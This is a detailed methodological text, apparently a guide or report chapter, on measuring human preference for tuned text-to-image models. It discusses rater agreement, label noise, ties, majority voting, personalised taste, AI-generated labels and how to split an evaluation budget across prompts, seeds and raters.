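FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP are both weak generators, so low agreement isn't limited to good images. It occurs when neither image is clearly better.

An agreement of 65.2% could arise if people split about 78 to 22 on every pair, or if they were unanimous on 30% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. In the second case, most of the pairs would contain almost no information about which image people prefer.

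Evaluators usually compare a tuned model with its own base model or another version of it, so they should expect agreement nearer to 65% than to 90% unless tuning has changed the images dramatically.

Low agreement among raters pulls the win rate towards 50%. Suppose most raters would prefer the tuned image on 70% of prompts and the base image on the other 30%. If they split 96 to 4 on every prompt (93% agreement), the tuned model gets about 69% of individual votes. If they split 78 to 22, it gets 61%. Detecting that smaller lead with 80% power takes about 160 votes on different prompts, compared with 57 for the 96 to 4 split.

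### How wording changes agreement

Otani and colleagues tested two versions of their questions on 100 real photographs and 100 Stable Diffusion images. The first version used typical five-point labels and asked about general quality. The second described each point more precisely and asked whether the image looked real or AI-generated. Agreement between raters (alpha) was higher with the second version, rising from 0.18 to 0.39 for realism and from 0.07 to 0.26 for match to the caption.

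Precise labels probably helped, but the realism question had also changed. It was now whether an image looks AI-generated, which is narrower than whether the image is good, and a charming cartoon would score badly on it. Higher agreement doesn't make a question a better measure of preference. To support a claim about what people like, the evaluator has to ask them what they like and accept more disagreement.

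Ku and colleagues also narrowed the task by giving raters a checklist for consistency with the request and for visual faults. Three people rated each model. Alpha was above 0.4 for 76% of the models, which included image editors as well as text-to-image generators.

Agreement also depends on the rating format. Wiles and colleagues compared ways of rating how well images matched their prompts. On the resampled set, alpha across four generators ranged from 0.66 to 0.82 for word-by-word marking, from 0.57 to 0.72 for lists of questions, and from 0.36 to 0.78 for an overall scale. For side-by-side comparisons, alpha was below 0.5 in 6 of 12 tests across both prompt sets.

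This seems to contradict Otani and colleagues, who argue that comparisons are usually easier and more consistent than ratings. But the raters may have been just as careful. Images rated one at a time range from complete failures to perfect matches, so even rough judgments produce substantial agreement. In a side-by-side comparison, both images may match the prompt about equally well, so the answer depends on small differences.

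The range of images may also partly explain why alpha for realism varied in the main study by Otani and colleagues, from 0.41 on COCO captions to 0.21 on PartiPrompts and 0.13 on DrawBench. Only the COCO test included real photographs, which scored far above the generated images on realism and so widened the range. The photographs stood out less on match to the prompt, and alpha for that measure fell only from 0.48 on COCO to 0.40 on PartiPrompts. Otani and colleagues suggest another cause, that DrawBench's difficult prompts made its images harder to judge. Alpha values from different sets of images therefore can't be used to compare raters directly.

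### How screening changes the result

Otani and colleagues then kept the more precise questions and varied who could take part. They posted the same task on the same day for four groups of Mechanical Turk workers, and three workers rated each image.

| Who could take part | Alpha, realism | Alpha, match to caption | Median time | Realism, Stable Diffusion | Realism, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
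| Experienced workers | 0.11 | 0.10 | 12 seconds | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| The same, in English-speaking countries | 0.39 | 0.26 | 16 seconds | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| The same, after passing a short test | 0.37 | 0.40 | 20 seconds | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| Workers with Amazon's "Master" status | 0.53 | 0.44 | 25 seconds | 2.65 | 4.58 |

The "Experienced" workers had each completed more than 5,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 99%. Despite this, they worked fast, rated inconsistently and were generous to the generated images. They rated the photographs only 0.97 points above Stable Diffusion's images on realism, about half the 1.93-point gap that the Masters found. A researcher who hired only the Experienced workers could have concluded that Stable Diffusion was nearly photorealistic.

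Each of the better filters has a drawback. Workers can get around a location filter with a virtual private network, the short test greatly slowed recruitment, and Amazon doesn't clearly explain how it awards Master status. Otani and colleagues chose the Masters for their main study because they agreed fairly well and didn't slow the work.

They also suggest removing raters afterwards if they agree poorly with the others. This can catch people who click at random, but it can also remove careful people with unusual taste. It is safer to include some pairs with an obvious answer, such as a clean image and a badly corrupted copy, and exclude only the raters who fail those.

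### How many people should judge each image

Otani and colleagues tested how much the number of raters affects the results. They collected 60 ratings for each of 26 images, made up of a real photograph and a Stable Diffusion image for each of 13 captions. They then drew smaller samples from the 60 ratings and recalculated the averages, repeating this 500 times at each sample size. With only a few ratings per image, the generated images sometimes scored higher than the photographs on how well they matched the caption.

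A rough calculation shows how this can happen. In the larger COCO study, the photographs scored 0.43 points higher than Stable Diffusion's images for matching the caption. If the gap is the same for these 13 captions and different people's ratings of one image have a standard deviation of 1.2, the generated images would get the higher average score about 18% of the time with one rating per image. That falls to about 6% with three ratings per image and well below 1% with ten.

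For small studies, Otani and colleagues suggest a gap of at least 0.5 points as a simple, conservative threshold. The 0.43-point gap in their large study falls below this threshold, but it is quite reliable because the study used 1,000 captions. The threshold can replace a proper margin of error when a paper reports only averages. Extra ratings reduce only the noise from raters, so even 60 people per image would not make 13 captions representative of other prompts.

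### Mistakes, near-ties and taste

Disagreement can come from carelessness, indifference or a real difference in taste. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give two examples from Pick-a-Pic in *When Preferences Diverge*. The first is a pair of images for a prompt about the Titanic sinking into a glass of water. They consider the recorded winner so clearly worse that the label must be a mistake. The second is a pair for a prompt about a girl who used to be a cat. They showed this pair to 25 people, and 18 preferred the recorded loser. The other seven agreed with the original user, who probably did not make a mistake.

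Agreement between raters can't separate these explanations. Suppose image A gets 70% of the votes and image B gets 30%. Everyone might prefer A but choose wrongly 30% of the time, or 30% of people might really prefer B. In both cases, two randomly chosen people agree with probability

0.7² + 0.3² = 58%.

Showing people the same pair again later, with the sides swapped, can help distinguish random mistakes from differences in taste. People will match their own earlier choice only 58% of the time if the votes for B are random mistakes, but almost every time if the votes reflect taste. Even a few repeated pairs per rater would help show which explanation is closer to the truth.

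Indifference also looks like a random mistake in this test, because people who like two images equally have no reason to choose the same one twice. A tie option or a rating scale helps to identify it. In the PAMELA dataset, Maerten and colleagues had people rate each image on a continuous slider, so tiny differences in position created apparent preferences. When they left out pairs that a person had scored similarly, their model's accuracy at predicting that person's choices rose from about 66% to nearly 80%, because many of its errors had been on near-ties.

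Careless votes do less harm when they are random than when they share a bias, such as overlooking extra fingers. If 20% of votes are coin tosses and the tuned model wins 65% of the rest, its overall win rate is 62%, so the evaluator underestimates its lead but still picks the right model.

### What a majority vote hides

Researchers often collect several votes on each comparison and keep only the majority's choice. This removes many random mistakes, but also minority tastes. It discards the votes of 28% of the people who judged the pair with the girl who used to be a cat.

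The loss is worse when the same people are in the minority every time. Suppose tuning makes every image more vivid, which 70% of people like and 30% dislike. The table compares this population with one in which everyone has the same taste and prefers the tuned image on 70% of prompts.

| | Stable minority of 30% | Everyone has the same taste |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model's share of individual votes | 70% | 70% |
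| Prompts it wins if everyone votes | 100% | 70% |
| Agreement between two people | 58% | 100% |
| Win rate for each person | 100% or 0% | 70% |

Majority rule makes a stable lead look larger, as in the earlier example with 35 judges per prompt, and adding judges makes it look larger still. Here the tuned model wins 78% of prompts when three randomly chosen people judge each one, 84% with five and 98% with 25, although 30% of people still dislike every image.

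The share of individual votes avoids this inflation, but it is 70% for both populations. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs a win rate for each person, so each rater must judge a reasonable number of pairs. With 20 pairs, a person's win rate has a margin of error of about 20 points. That is too wide to distinguish 60% from 70%, but narrow enough to easily identify a group that nearly always prefers the base model.

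### Predicting what one person likes

PAMELA gives the clearest evidence here that some of this disagreement reflects stable taste. About 200 people each rated 365 images on average. Maerten and colleagues trained a model to predict each person's ratings from the image, the prompt, and the person's background and earlier ratings.

For people outside the training data, the model estimated each person's taste from 15 of their ratings. It then correctly predicted 66.3% of their choices between images, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, which gives an image the same score no matter who is judging it. Estimating individual taste helped a little, but most of the accuracy came from a general measure of quality.

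A harder test used only pairs on which people disagreed. If one person prefers image A and another prefers B, a single score for everyone must be wrong about one of them, so it can do no better than 50%. The personalized model correctly predicted 61.4% of these choices for people in its training data and 55.2% for new people, which suggests that individual taste is only partly predictable.

Maerten and colleagues also tested whether personalization produced images that people liked more. For six people from the dataset, they had a language model rewrite prompts repeatedly and kept the versions that scored best for each person. They then collected 7,650 blind comparisons on 18 prompts and converted them into ratings on the Elo scale.

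| How the prompt was chosen | Rating |
|---|---|
| For the person judging | 1065 |
| For one of the other people | 1038 |
| Original prompt | 1016 |
| For HPSv3 | 959 |
| For Q-Align, a general quality scorer | 922 |

The first two ratings imply that people would choose an image made for them over one made for somebody else about 54% of the time, and over the original about 57% of the time. The gain from personalization is real but modest, and six people are too few to know how it varies. The experiment changed only the prompts, so tuning a generator for each person might work better or worse.

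The same study offers weaker evidence about age. Prompts optimized for younger people produced more saturated images, and Maerten and colleagues conclude that reward models may reflect the tastes of particular groups of annotators. But their model predicted that younger people would like these images, and asking people of different ages to compare them would be a more direct test.

*ImageGem* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) infers people's taste from what they do rather than from ratings. It uses records from 57,000 users of Civitai, a site where people share images and small add-ons that change a generator's style. The cleaned dataset has 4.9 million images and shows which prompts and styles each person uses, on a much larger scale than any rating study could.

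However, people may upload images in a style they don't prefer, whether to advertise their add-ons, try something out or please an audience. The site's emoji reactions are closer to votes, but the dataset has only totals for each image, so nobody can use them to study one person's taste. When Guo and colleagues built preference pairs to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5, they chose the winners by HPS v2 score. Those pairs therefore reflect HPS v2's estimate of average taste, even though the images came from a diverse group of users.

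They also adjusted add-ons towards three users' styles and reported a closer match, but they measured the match with automatic models. PAMELA's smaller study is better evidence that personalization works, because the people whose tastes were being matched judged the images themselves.

### Tuning that reduces minority influence

Zhang and colleagues address the opposite problem in *When Preferences Diverge*. They want to stop minority labels from interfering with what a generator learns from the majority. Their method, Adaptive-DPO, compares predictions from several snapshots of the model during training. A pair gets a high minority score, u, when the snapshots tend to contradict its label and their predictions also vary. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the pair then receives the weight

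1 / (1 + 10u).

A pair with u = 0 counts fully, and one with u = 0.1 counts half as much. Zhang and colleagues distinguish mistaken labels from unusual but valid preferences, yet the method reduces the influence of both. In the cat example, the seven people who preferred the recorded winner would have less influence on the tuned model, just as careless raters would.

On the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, Adaptive-DPO raised the average ImageReward score to 0.42, compared with 0.23 for Diffusion-DPO, and also raised PickScore and HPS. These scorers all estimate a shared taste, so their scores can't show whether people with minority tastes liked the images less. Testing that would require finding such people and showing them images from both models.

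### One average or several groups

A company choosing one default model has good reason to use the average. If the voters resemble its customers, the share of individual votes for the new model estimates how often a customer would prefer that model's image. The average also uses all the data, while splitting raters into groups leaves fewer people in each and creates more chances of a false positive. The small gain from personalization in PAMELA suggests that a shared standard of quality still explains much of what people choose.

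An average win rate can hide that a whole group is worse off with the tuned model. Suppose 80% of raters are under 35 and choose the tuned model over the base model 65% of the time, while older raters choose it 40% of the time. The overall win rate is 60%. If half of the product's real users are older, the expected win rate drops to 52.5%, and those older users would be better off with the base model.

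Reporting groups separately reveals this only if each group has enough people. For example, ten older raters might make ten judgments each and choose the tuned model 40% of the time. If judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, these 100 judgments provide only as much information as about 27 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 18 points. The evaluator couldn't tell whether older people in general dislike the model or just these ten. A hundred older raters making one judgment each would reduce the margin to just under 10 points.

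Grouping raters by age, gender or country may also hide disagreement. If the 30% of people who dislike vivid images are spread evenly across all ages, every age group will have the same 70% win rate. The split would show up in each rater's own win rate. An evaluator can report the share of individual votes as the main result, alongside the distribution of win rates across raters. Demographic groups can be added if they were chosen in advance and are large enough. A service that finds a stable minority can keep the base model available as an option.

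## What a preference label means and how noisy it is

A rater comparing two images may find that one fits the prompt better, the other has richer colours, and both have a malformed hand. Most datasets record only which image won. To interpret such a label, an evaluator needs to know which qualities decided the vote and how often such labels are wrong.

### Written rules and open choices

For HPD v2, Wu and colleagues gave labelers written rules for cases where appeal, rendering quality and alignment with the prompt conflict. Labelers were to rank Image (A) higher if it was more appealing and better rendered, "even if Image (B) aligns better with the prompt". They were also to rank an image higher if the other was badly distorted or blurry. For the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", the guidance ranks an image of a cat with elf ears instead of horns above one that is blurry and structurally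 broken.

Under the labeling guidance, match to the prompt is the main criterion only when two images are about equally attractive. The guidance also includes a warning that machine translation can garble names, which suggests that some labelers read the prompts in translation. That would make the match harder to judge.

"Preferred" in HPD v2 therefore means roughly "better looking, with match to the prompt as a tiebreaker". The study in *FOCUS* put match to the prompt first and used visual appeal as the tiebreaker, so the two sets of rules could pick different winners from the same images. The HPD v2 rules may help explain why an aesthetic predictor that ignores the prompt matched 76.8% of the human choices in that dataset.

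Such rules can produce circular choices. Suppose image A fits the prompt best but is the plainest, image C is the most attractive but fits worst, and B is in between. A and B are about equally attractive, so A beats B because it fits the prompt better. B beats C for the same reason. But C is clearly more attractive than A, so C beats A. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce all three results, and a labeler who has to rank the images can't record them either.

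Pick-a-Pic had no such rules, which is closer to how people use an image service but makes its labels harder to interpret than HPD v2's. However, HPD v2's labels partly reflect priorities that the researchers set.

### Winning images with lower scores

*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that winning images in Pick-a-Pic v1, which has 511,840 decided pairs and 71,907 ties, often score lower than the losing images on particular qualities. Nearly half of the winners had a lower aesthetic score. About 40% had a lower CLIP score, and about 40% had a lower VQAScore, both of which measure how well an image matches its prompt. Over 70% had either a lower aesthetic score or a lower CLIP score.

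These are automatic scores, so a winner with a lower aesthetic score may not look worse to people. An aesthetic predictor that disagrees with nearly half the votes predicts them hardly better than a coin toss. Two unrelated scores would also produce roughly the 70% figure. If one disagrees with half the votes and the other with 40%, at least one will disagree on 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of pairs. The results are consistent with people trading one quality for another, but scorer errors and careless votes could produce the same pattern.

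The same paper gives better evidence that the mixture matters, because it shows the effect of filtering the pairs. Its reward model scores images that are still partly noisy. If an image won because of its fine detail, the noise may hide that detail and make the loser look better. The researchers therefore kept only pairs in which the winner scored at least as high as the loser on both measures of prompt match. They also tried three limits on how far the winner's aesthetic score could fall below the loser's. They trained a reward model on each set of pairs and used it to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5.

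| Lowest aesthetic gap allowed | Pairs kept | Aesthetic score | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned generator | – | 5.47 | 42.6 | 20.56 |
| No filter | 511,840 | 5.77 | 45.7 | 21.49 |
| 0 | 101,573 | 6.39 | 45.8 | 21.61 |
| −0.5 | 168,539 | 5.95 | 48.4 | 21.69 |
| −1 | 201,885 | 5.75 | 48.6 | 21.47 |

Compared with no filter, the strictest filter improved looks the most but barely changed the GenEval score for accuracy. Relaxing the aesthetic limit had the opposite effect. The differences in PickScore are small and have no error bars, but the shift between looks and accuracy is large. All four tuned models learned from the votes of Pick-a-Pic's users, but the researchers decided how much looks should count when they chose the middle filter for its balance of the two qualities.

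### What each form of label loses

| Form | What the rater does | What the label loses |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks one of two images | Ties, the strength of the preference and the reason for it |
| Choice with ties | Picks one or declares a tie | Strength and reason; whether a tie means both are good, both are bad or the rater can't decide |
| Ranking | Puts several images in order | The size of each gap, circular choices and usually ties |
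| Rating scale | Scores each image | Small differences between images with the same score; comparability between strict and generous raters |
| Separate labels | Judges each quality in turn | How the rater weighs the qualities, unless there is also an overall question |

Later processing can discard more information. Zhang and colleagues at Kuaishou converted MHP's ratings into wins, losses and ties, so a 5 against a 4 counts the same as a 5 against a 1. Averaging three raters' results loses more detail. If a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, two wins and a loss average 0.67, and so do one win and two ties, even though the raters disagree in the first case and have at most a slight preference for the same image in the second.

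MHP's separate labels show that an overall vote can reveal little about defects. PickScore matched the overall labels on 69.5% of pairs and the labels for aesthetics and prompt match on about 71%. It matched only 56.7% of the labels for detail quality, which covers distorted hands, faces and objects. The MHP team's own scorer, trained on all four kinds of label, matched 85.2% of the detail labels. Detail faults can therefore be predicted from the images, but a scorer trained on overall votes mostly misses them. This fits the earlier finding that HPS hardly penalized malformed objects.

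The same scorer reached about 84% on aesthetics and on prompt match but only 74.2% on the overall labels, perhaps because raters agree more about each quality than about how to weigh them. An evaluator with a limited budget should ask for an overall choice first, because the claim under test is about overall preference, and add separate questions about prompt match and defects on a subset of the comparisons.

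### Ties and the win rate

Dropping ties can make a small lead look larger. In *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had about 20 people compare images from differently tuned models. When raters judged which image followed the prompt better, the paper's method won 53.4% of the decided comparisons, but 49.8% of all comparisons were ties. Raters therefore chose its image in about 27% of all comparisons and the rival's in about 23%. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 51.7%.

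In general, dropping ties divides the lead over 50% by the share of decided comparisons. Here, that raises the lead from 1.7 points to 3.4. Both figures are valid. The higher one describes the comparisons in which people noticed a difference, and the lower one is closer to what a forced choice would give if undecided raters picked at random.

Undecided raters may not pick at random, though. If they all clicked the left image and the tuned model's image was always on the left, the same opinions would give the tuned model a forced-choice win rate of about 77%. Pham and colleagues avoided this by allowing ties and balancing which model appeared on each side.

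Ties are also useful in training, because a model can learn from them that two images are equally good. An evaluator should publish the numbers of wins, losses and ties so that readers can calculate either rate.

### What random flips do

Suppose people would choose the tuned model's image in a share p of comparisons, but each recorded label has a chance e of being the wrong way round. The tuned model gets credit for its real wins that stay correct and its real losses that flip:

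observed win rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

With a true win rate of 60% and 20% flips, this is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The formula can also be written as

observed win rate = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5),

so random flips shrink the lead over 50% by a factor of 1 − 2e without changing which model is ahead. A 20% flip rate has the same effect as 40% of votes being coin tosses, since half of the tosses come out right by luck.

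The smaller lead takes more data to detect. An evaluator needs about 195 prompts to detect a true preference rate of 60% with the usual 80% power, but about 545 when label noise lowers the observed rate to 56%. If the label error rate e is known, the evaluator can recover the true lead over 50% by dividing the observed lead by 1 − 2e, but the margin of error grows by the same factor. On 500 prompts, an observed rate of 56% ± 4.4 points becomes a corrected rate of 60% ± 7.3 points.

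Flipped labels also limit measured accuracy. If 20% of labels are flipped, a reward model that always picks the image people really prefer scores only 80%, because it disagrees with every flipped label. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. The measured gap between the two models is therefore six points, although the true gap is ten.

Agreement between raters gives a rough estimate of this ceiling. If everyone has the same preferences and each person errs independently at rate e, two people agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². The 78.1% agreement on HPD v2 then implies an error rate of about 12.5% and a ceiling of 87.5%. Wu and colleagues found that one person matched the average ranking on 85.0% of pairs, close to this estimate. But errors are much more common on pairs of similar images, so the ceiling is probably lower when comparing a tuned model with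 its base.

Flipping training labels has a similar effect on the tuned model. *When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang et al.) flipped random labels in Pick-a-Pic v2 and then tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. The table shows the gains over the untuned model.

| Labels flipped | 1 − 2e | ImageReward gain | Share of gain left | PickScore gain | Share of gain left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.31 | 100% | 0.47 | 100% |
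| 10% | 80% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.33 | 70% |
| 20% | 60% | 0.15 | 48% | 0.25 | 53% |
| 30% | 40% | 0.10 | 32% | 0.14 | 30% |

The gains shrink roughly as 1 − 2e, though slightly faster. The original labels already contain errors, but the comparison still holds because each independent source of flips multiplies the signal by its own factor of 1 − 2e. If the original error rate is 12.5%, the signal is 75% of the ideal before anyone flips a label, and randomly flipping 20% of the labels reduces it to 45%.

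Tuning with 30% of the labels flipped still improved the model, which had an average ImageReward score of −0.15 before tuning. The paper calls the damage from flipping severe and points out that the tuned model's average score falls below zero at this flip rate. Random errors waste data, but they don't train the generator to produce the opposite of what people want.

### Errors that favour one side

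The shrinkage formula works only if errors are equally likely in both directions. Suppose the tuned model makes vivid images, raters overlook malformed hands when colours are vivid, and the model's true win rate is 60%. If raters wrongly choose its image in 20% of the cases where the base model's is better, and make no other mistakes, the observed win rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 68%. If the bias runs the other way, and raters wrongly reject its image in 20% of the cases where it is better, the observed win rate is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, and the tuned model appears worse than the base model.

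A systematic error can enlarge, shrink or reverse a lead, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't correct it. Agreement between raters doesn't reveal it either, because people who share a bias tend to agree. Detecting it requires a different source of judgment, such as careful inspection of hands, and estimating its direction requires knowing which kinds of image the error benefits.

Systematic errors are the main risk of training on labels from AI models, which tend to make the same mistake each time.

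### Labels from AI models

Pham and colleagues used the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL to label preference pairs. Its labels matched the human ones on about 83% of their Pick-a-Pic pairs and 93% of their HPD v2 pairs. When the labels differed, Qwen tended to choose images with coherent content and consistent style, and often gave too little weight to requests such as "8k" or "hyper-detailed". People cared more about photorealism, even when an image missed some of the requested style.

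To correct this, the team used human labels for 1,250 pairs and Qwen's for another 3,750. They also collected Qwen's labels on the first 1,250, so that they could measure its mistakes. Their training loss is

average loss with Qwen's labels on all pairs + average of (loss with human label − loss with Qwen's label) on the human-labelled pairs.

The second part is zero when Qwen and the person agree. When they disagree, it replaces the effect of Qwen's label with that of the person's, and gives this correction extra weight to make up for similar mistakes on pairs without human labels. If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample, then on average the corrected loss equals the loss with human labels, however biased Qwen is.

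An evaluator can correct a win rate in the same way. Suppose an AI judge prefers the tuned model on 70% of 3,000 prompts. In a random sample of 300 of those prompts, the judge also prefers it on 70%, but people prefer it on 60%. The corrected estimate is 70 + (60 − 70) = 60%. If the judge and the people disagree on 20% of the sample, the margin of error is about 5.0 points, compared with 5.5 from the 300 human judgments alone. The correction removes the bias, but the 3,000 AI judgments add little precision unless the judge agrees closely with people.

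Human raters preferred the corrected model to one trained as if Qwen's labels were human. Excluding ties, they chose the corrected model in 57.3% of comparisons on visual quality and 54.1% on general preference, with margins of error just under four points. A model trained with human labels on all 5,000 pairs beat the corrected model 54.0% to 46.0% on general preference, so Qwen's labels didn't fully replace human ones.

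Human raters didn't compare the corrected model with one trained only on the 1,250 human labels, so the evidence that Qwen's labels helped comes from automatic scores, such as a rise in PickScore from 21.76 to 21.91 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The team also used PickScore to select the training pairs. With randomly selected pairs, the correction's PickScore advantage over simple mixing fell from 0.20 to 0.06, although its ImageReward advantage remained.

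### Better alignment or a different target

When a method does better than training on the original labels, it may have removed mistakes or replaced the voters' preferences with something else that the scorers rate highly. The relabelling experiment in *When Preferences Diverge* shows how hard it can be to tell which happened. For each Pick-a-Pic pair, Zhang and colleagues combined the human label with the choices of PickScore, ImageReward, HPS and an aesthetic predictor, and used the majority choice as the new label, so the person's vote mattered only when the four scorers split evenly. If at least three scorers favoured the other image, the label changed, whether the person had been careless or had wanted something the scorers couldn't detect.

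Training with Diffusion-DPO on the new labels raised the ImageReward score from 0.16 to 0.32 and improved the other three scores. But the same four scorers had changed the labels, so the improvement was almost guaranteed and doesn't show that Pick-a-Pic's users would like the images more.

Chen and colleagues replaced the votes with 512 pairs, each a professional photograph and a damaged copy of it. Tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these pairs worked about as well as tuning it on 851,000 labelled pairs by PickScore (21.04 against 21.03) and better by HPSv3 (7.33 against 6.80). In a small study with 18 participants and 60 prompts, people also preferred the team's tuned version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to the models it was compared with.

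Most of the gain came from the first of two training stages, which pulled the generator towards the photographs. The second stage compared the photographs with their damaged copies. PickScore rose from 20.65 to 20.87 with the first stage alone, to 20.74 with the second alone, and to 21.04 with both. The team chose colourful photographs from HPD v3, the dataset behind HPSv3, and kept the 512 with the highest PickScore, so part of the gain on both scorers may reflect this selection.

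Another experiment makes a change of target a more likely explanation. When the team replaced the photographs with popular AI-generated images from Civitai, the tuned model did better on all six automatic measures, with a PickScore of 21.57 and an HPSv3 score of 8.67, so real photographs were not essential. Carefully chosen examples of almost any attractive style may raise these scores, and the choice of examples determines the style. A generator that imitates professional photographs could be better for product shots but worse for anime.

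To test whether such a method serves the original voters better, an evaluator should show people from the same population new images made from their own prompts and ask them the original question. Results for each style would show whether the improvement is general or limited to the new target. Comparing the method with plain fine-tuning on the same preferred images would show how much the examples contribute without preference training.

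### Checking a set of labels

Relabelling a random sample is the most direct check for label noise. For 200 pairs, an evaluator can ask several new raters which image they prefer overall, with ties allowed, and then which fits the prompt better and which has more defects. If the new majority contradicts 20% of the original labels, the margin of error on that share is about 5.5 points. The answers to the extra questions show whether the contradictions come mainly from prompt fit or from defects. Some contradictions will reflect differences in taste, so if the new majority is reliable, 20% is an upper estimate of the share of original labels that are mistakes.

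The sample should include pairs that passed the existing checks. For MHP, inspectors reviewed 20% of the annotations and sent back any that differed greatly from their own to be relabelled. This catches careless work but also pulls the labels towards the inspectors' views. For HPD v2, checkers used recall at 2, which presumably accepts a labeller's top image if it is among the checker's top two. With four images, a random choice would pass half the time.

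Repeated pairs, which help to separate mistakes from taste, can also give an estimate of a rater's error rate if they come well apart and without warning. If a rater repeats c of their choices and errs independently each time, the error rate is

e = (1 − √(2c − 1)) / 2.

If a rater repeats 82% of their choices when shown the same pairs again, the implied error rate is 10%. If they repeat 68%, it is 20%. A rater who remembers a pair will seem more reliable than they are, and a shared bias won't show up. Measuring repeat agreement also requires a record of who made each judgment, which the HPD v2 team didn't keep.

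Swapping the left and right images between the two showings tests whether raters favor one side. If the tuned model wins 66% of comparisons when its image is on the left and 54% when it is on the right, the average is 60% and position shifts the result by six points in each direction. Showing each model equally often on each side removes this bias from the average. With an AI judge, the evaluator can run every pair in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the choice changes.

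## Planning an evaluation across prompts, raters and labels

A small team can run a sound evaluation for less than a thousand dollars in rater fees if it makes the main choices before anyone sees an image. In the earlier example of the image service for small businesses, flyers make up 50% of requests, product photos 30% and logos 20%. The service's developers have tuned a model and need to decide whether to make it the default.

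### From the claim to the images

The team first writes out the full claim, such as "Small-business owners prefer the tuned model's image to the base model's, for requests like those our customers send." It also writes down the lowest win rate that would justify switching, here 55% with ties counted as half wins. The claim determines who has to judge the images and where the prompts come from.

The obvious baseline for a preference-tuned model is its base model. A version of the base model fine-tuned only on the preferred images would show whether the preference training added anything. Ku and colleagues ran each model at its default or recommended settings and allowed no prompt engineering, which is easy to reproduce. This team instead chooses the best guidance scale for each model on about 100 separate prompts, then keeps it fixed.

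The team then draws the stratified prompt set, keeps the customers' original wording, and generates four images per prompt from each model. Averaging scores over several seeds can make them more reliable. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test for stereotypes in generated images, reports a correlation of 0.62 between scores from two single seeds and a reliability of 0.83 for the average of three. The standard formula used for the second figure predicts 0.87 for four seeds. Using several seeds also shows how much a model's quality varies. In *TIQA* (2026), a study of text in generated images, several generators had similar average scores but very different spreads across five seeds.

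Both models can start from the same noise, as in *Images Talk Back* (2026), which used six seeds for each GenEval prompt. But this team's claim is about which images customers would prefer to receive, so the team should pair images made from different noise, matching the tuned model's first image with the base model's second, and so on.

Some attempts to generate an image will fail or end in a refusal. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues kept the first valid output within a fixed number of retries and recorded failures separately. The team should do the same and never pick the best-looking image by hand.

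### Scores first, then people

Before paying any raters, the team scores every image with two held-out reward models from different families and measures how similar the four images for each prompt are. If the held-out scores fall while the training reward rises, looking at 50 pairs may be enough to reject the model.

Raters then see one image from each model, with the model names hidden and the left and right positions balanced. They first answer the overall question, "Which image would you rather receive for this request?", by choosing left, right or no preference. For some pairs they also say which image fits the request better and which has more defects, with a tie option for each. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) used a similar format for paintings, with a win, tie or loss for each quality. Its software blocked answers for the first ten seconds, and the annotators' median times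 ranged from 21 to 28 seconds per pair.

An entry test can select raters for their taste as well as their attention. For HPD v3, Ma and colleagues admitted only people who matched professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Someone guessing would pass less than 1% of the time, but someone with a 70% chance of agreeing with the artists on each pair would still pass only 24% of the time. That filter is reasonable for studying expert judgment but poorly suited to a claim about ordinary customers. This team should screen raters with a few pairs that have an obvious answer.

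### How error divides between prompts, seeds and raters

Suppose each prompt has one pair of images, and the share of people who would choose the tuned image averages 0.5 across prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance between prompts is then 0.3² = 0.09. A single vote is a win or a loss, so its total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The remaining 0.16 comes from variation among votes on the same pair.

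With n prompts and k raters for each, and ignoring differences between raters for now, the variance of the measured win rate is

0.09 / n + 0.16 / (n × k).

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this. The table shows three ways to spend 5,000 judgments.

| Prompts | Raters per prompt | Variance from prompts | Variance from votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.000900 | 0.000032 | ±6.0 points |
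| 1,000 | 5 | 0.000090 | 0.000032 | ±2.2 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.000018 | 0.000032 | ±1.4 |

The votes add the same amount of uncertainty each time because there are always 5,000 of them. Only more prompts reduce the rest. With 100 prompts, even a million raters per prompt would leave a margin of error of 5.9 points.

The assumed standard deviation of 0.3 is plausible. It implies that two raters agree on 1 − 2 × 0.16 = 68% of pairs, and Wu and colleagues found 65.2% agreement on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. Their figure would imply a standard deviation of 0.28 if each model won half the votes.

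Some of the 0.09 comes from the seeds, since another pair of images for the same prompt might have had a different winner. Let P be the variance that belongs to the prompt itself, S the variance between image pairs for one prompt, and V the variance between votes on one pair. With m image pairs per prompt and k raters per pair, the total is

P / n + S / (n × m) + V / (n × m × k).

Suppose the 0.09 splits into P = 0.06 and S = 0.03. If five raters judge the same pair for each of 1,000 prompts, the margin is still 2.2 points. If the five raters judge different pairs for each prompt, it falls to 1.9. Both designs use the same number of paid judgments, so a team that collects several votes per prompt to improve precision should spread them over different image pairs.

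### When one rater per prompt is too few

New prompts aren't free. Someone has to collect them, remove private details and sort them into strata. If a new prompt costs c times as much as a judgment, the best number of raters per prompt is

k = √(c × 0.16 / 0.09).

If a prompt costs the same as a judgment, the best number of raters per prompt, k, is 1.3. If a prompt costs ten times as much, k is 4.2. In the second case, a budget worth 5,000 judgments would give a margin of error of about 3.7 points with four raters per prompt and 4.6 with one.

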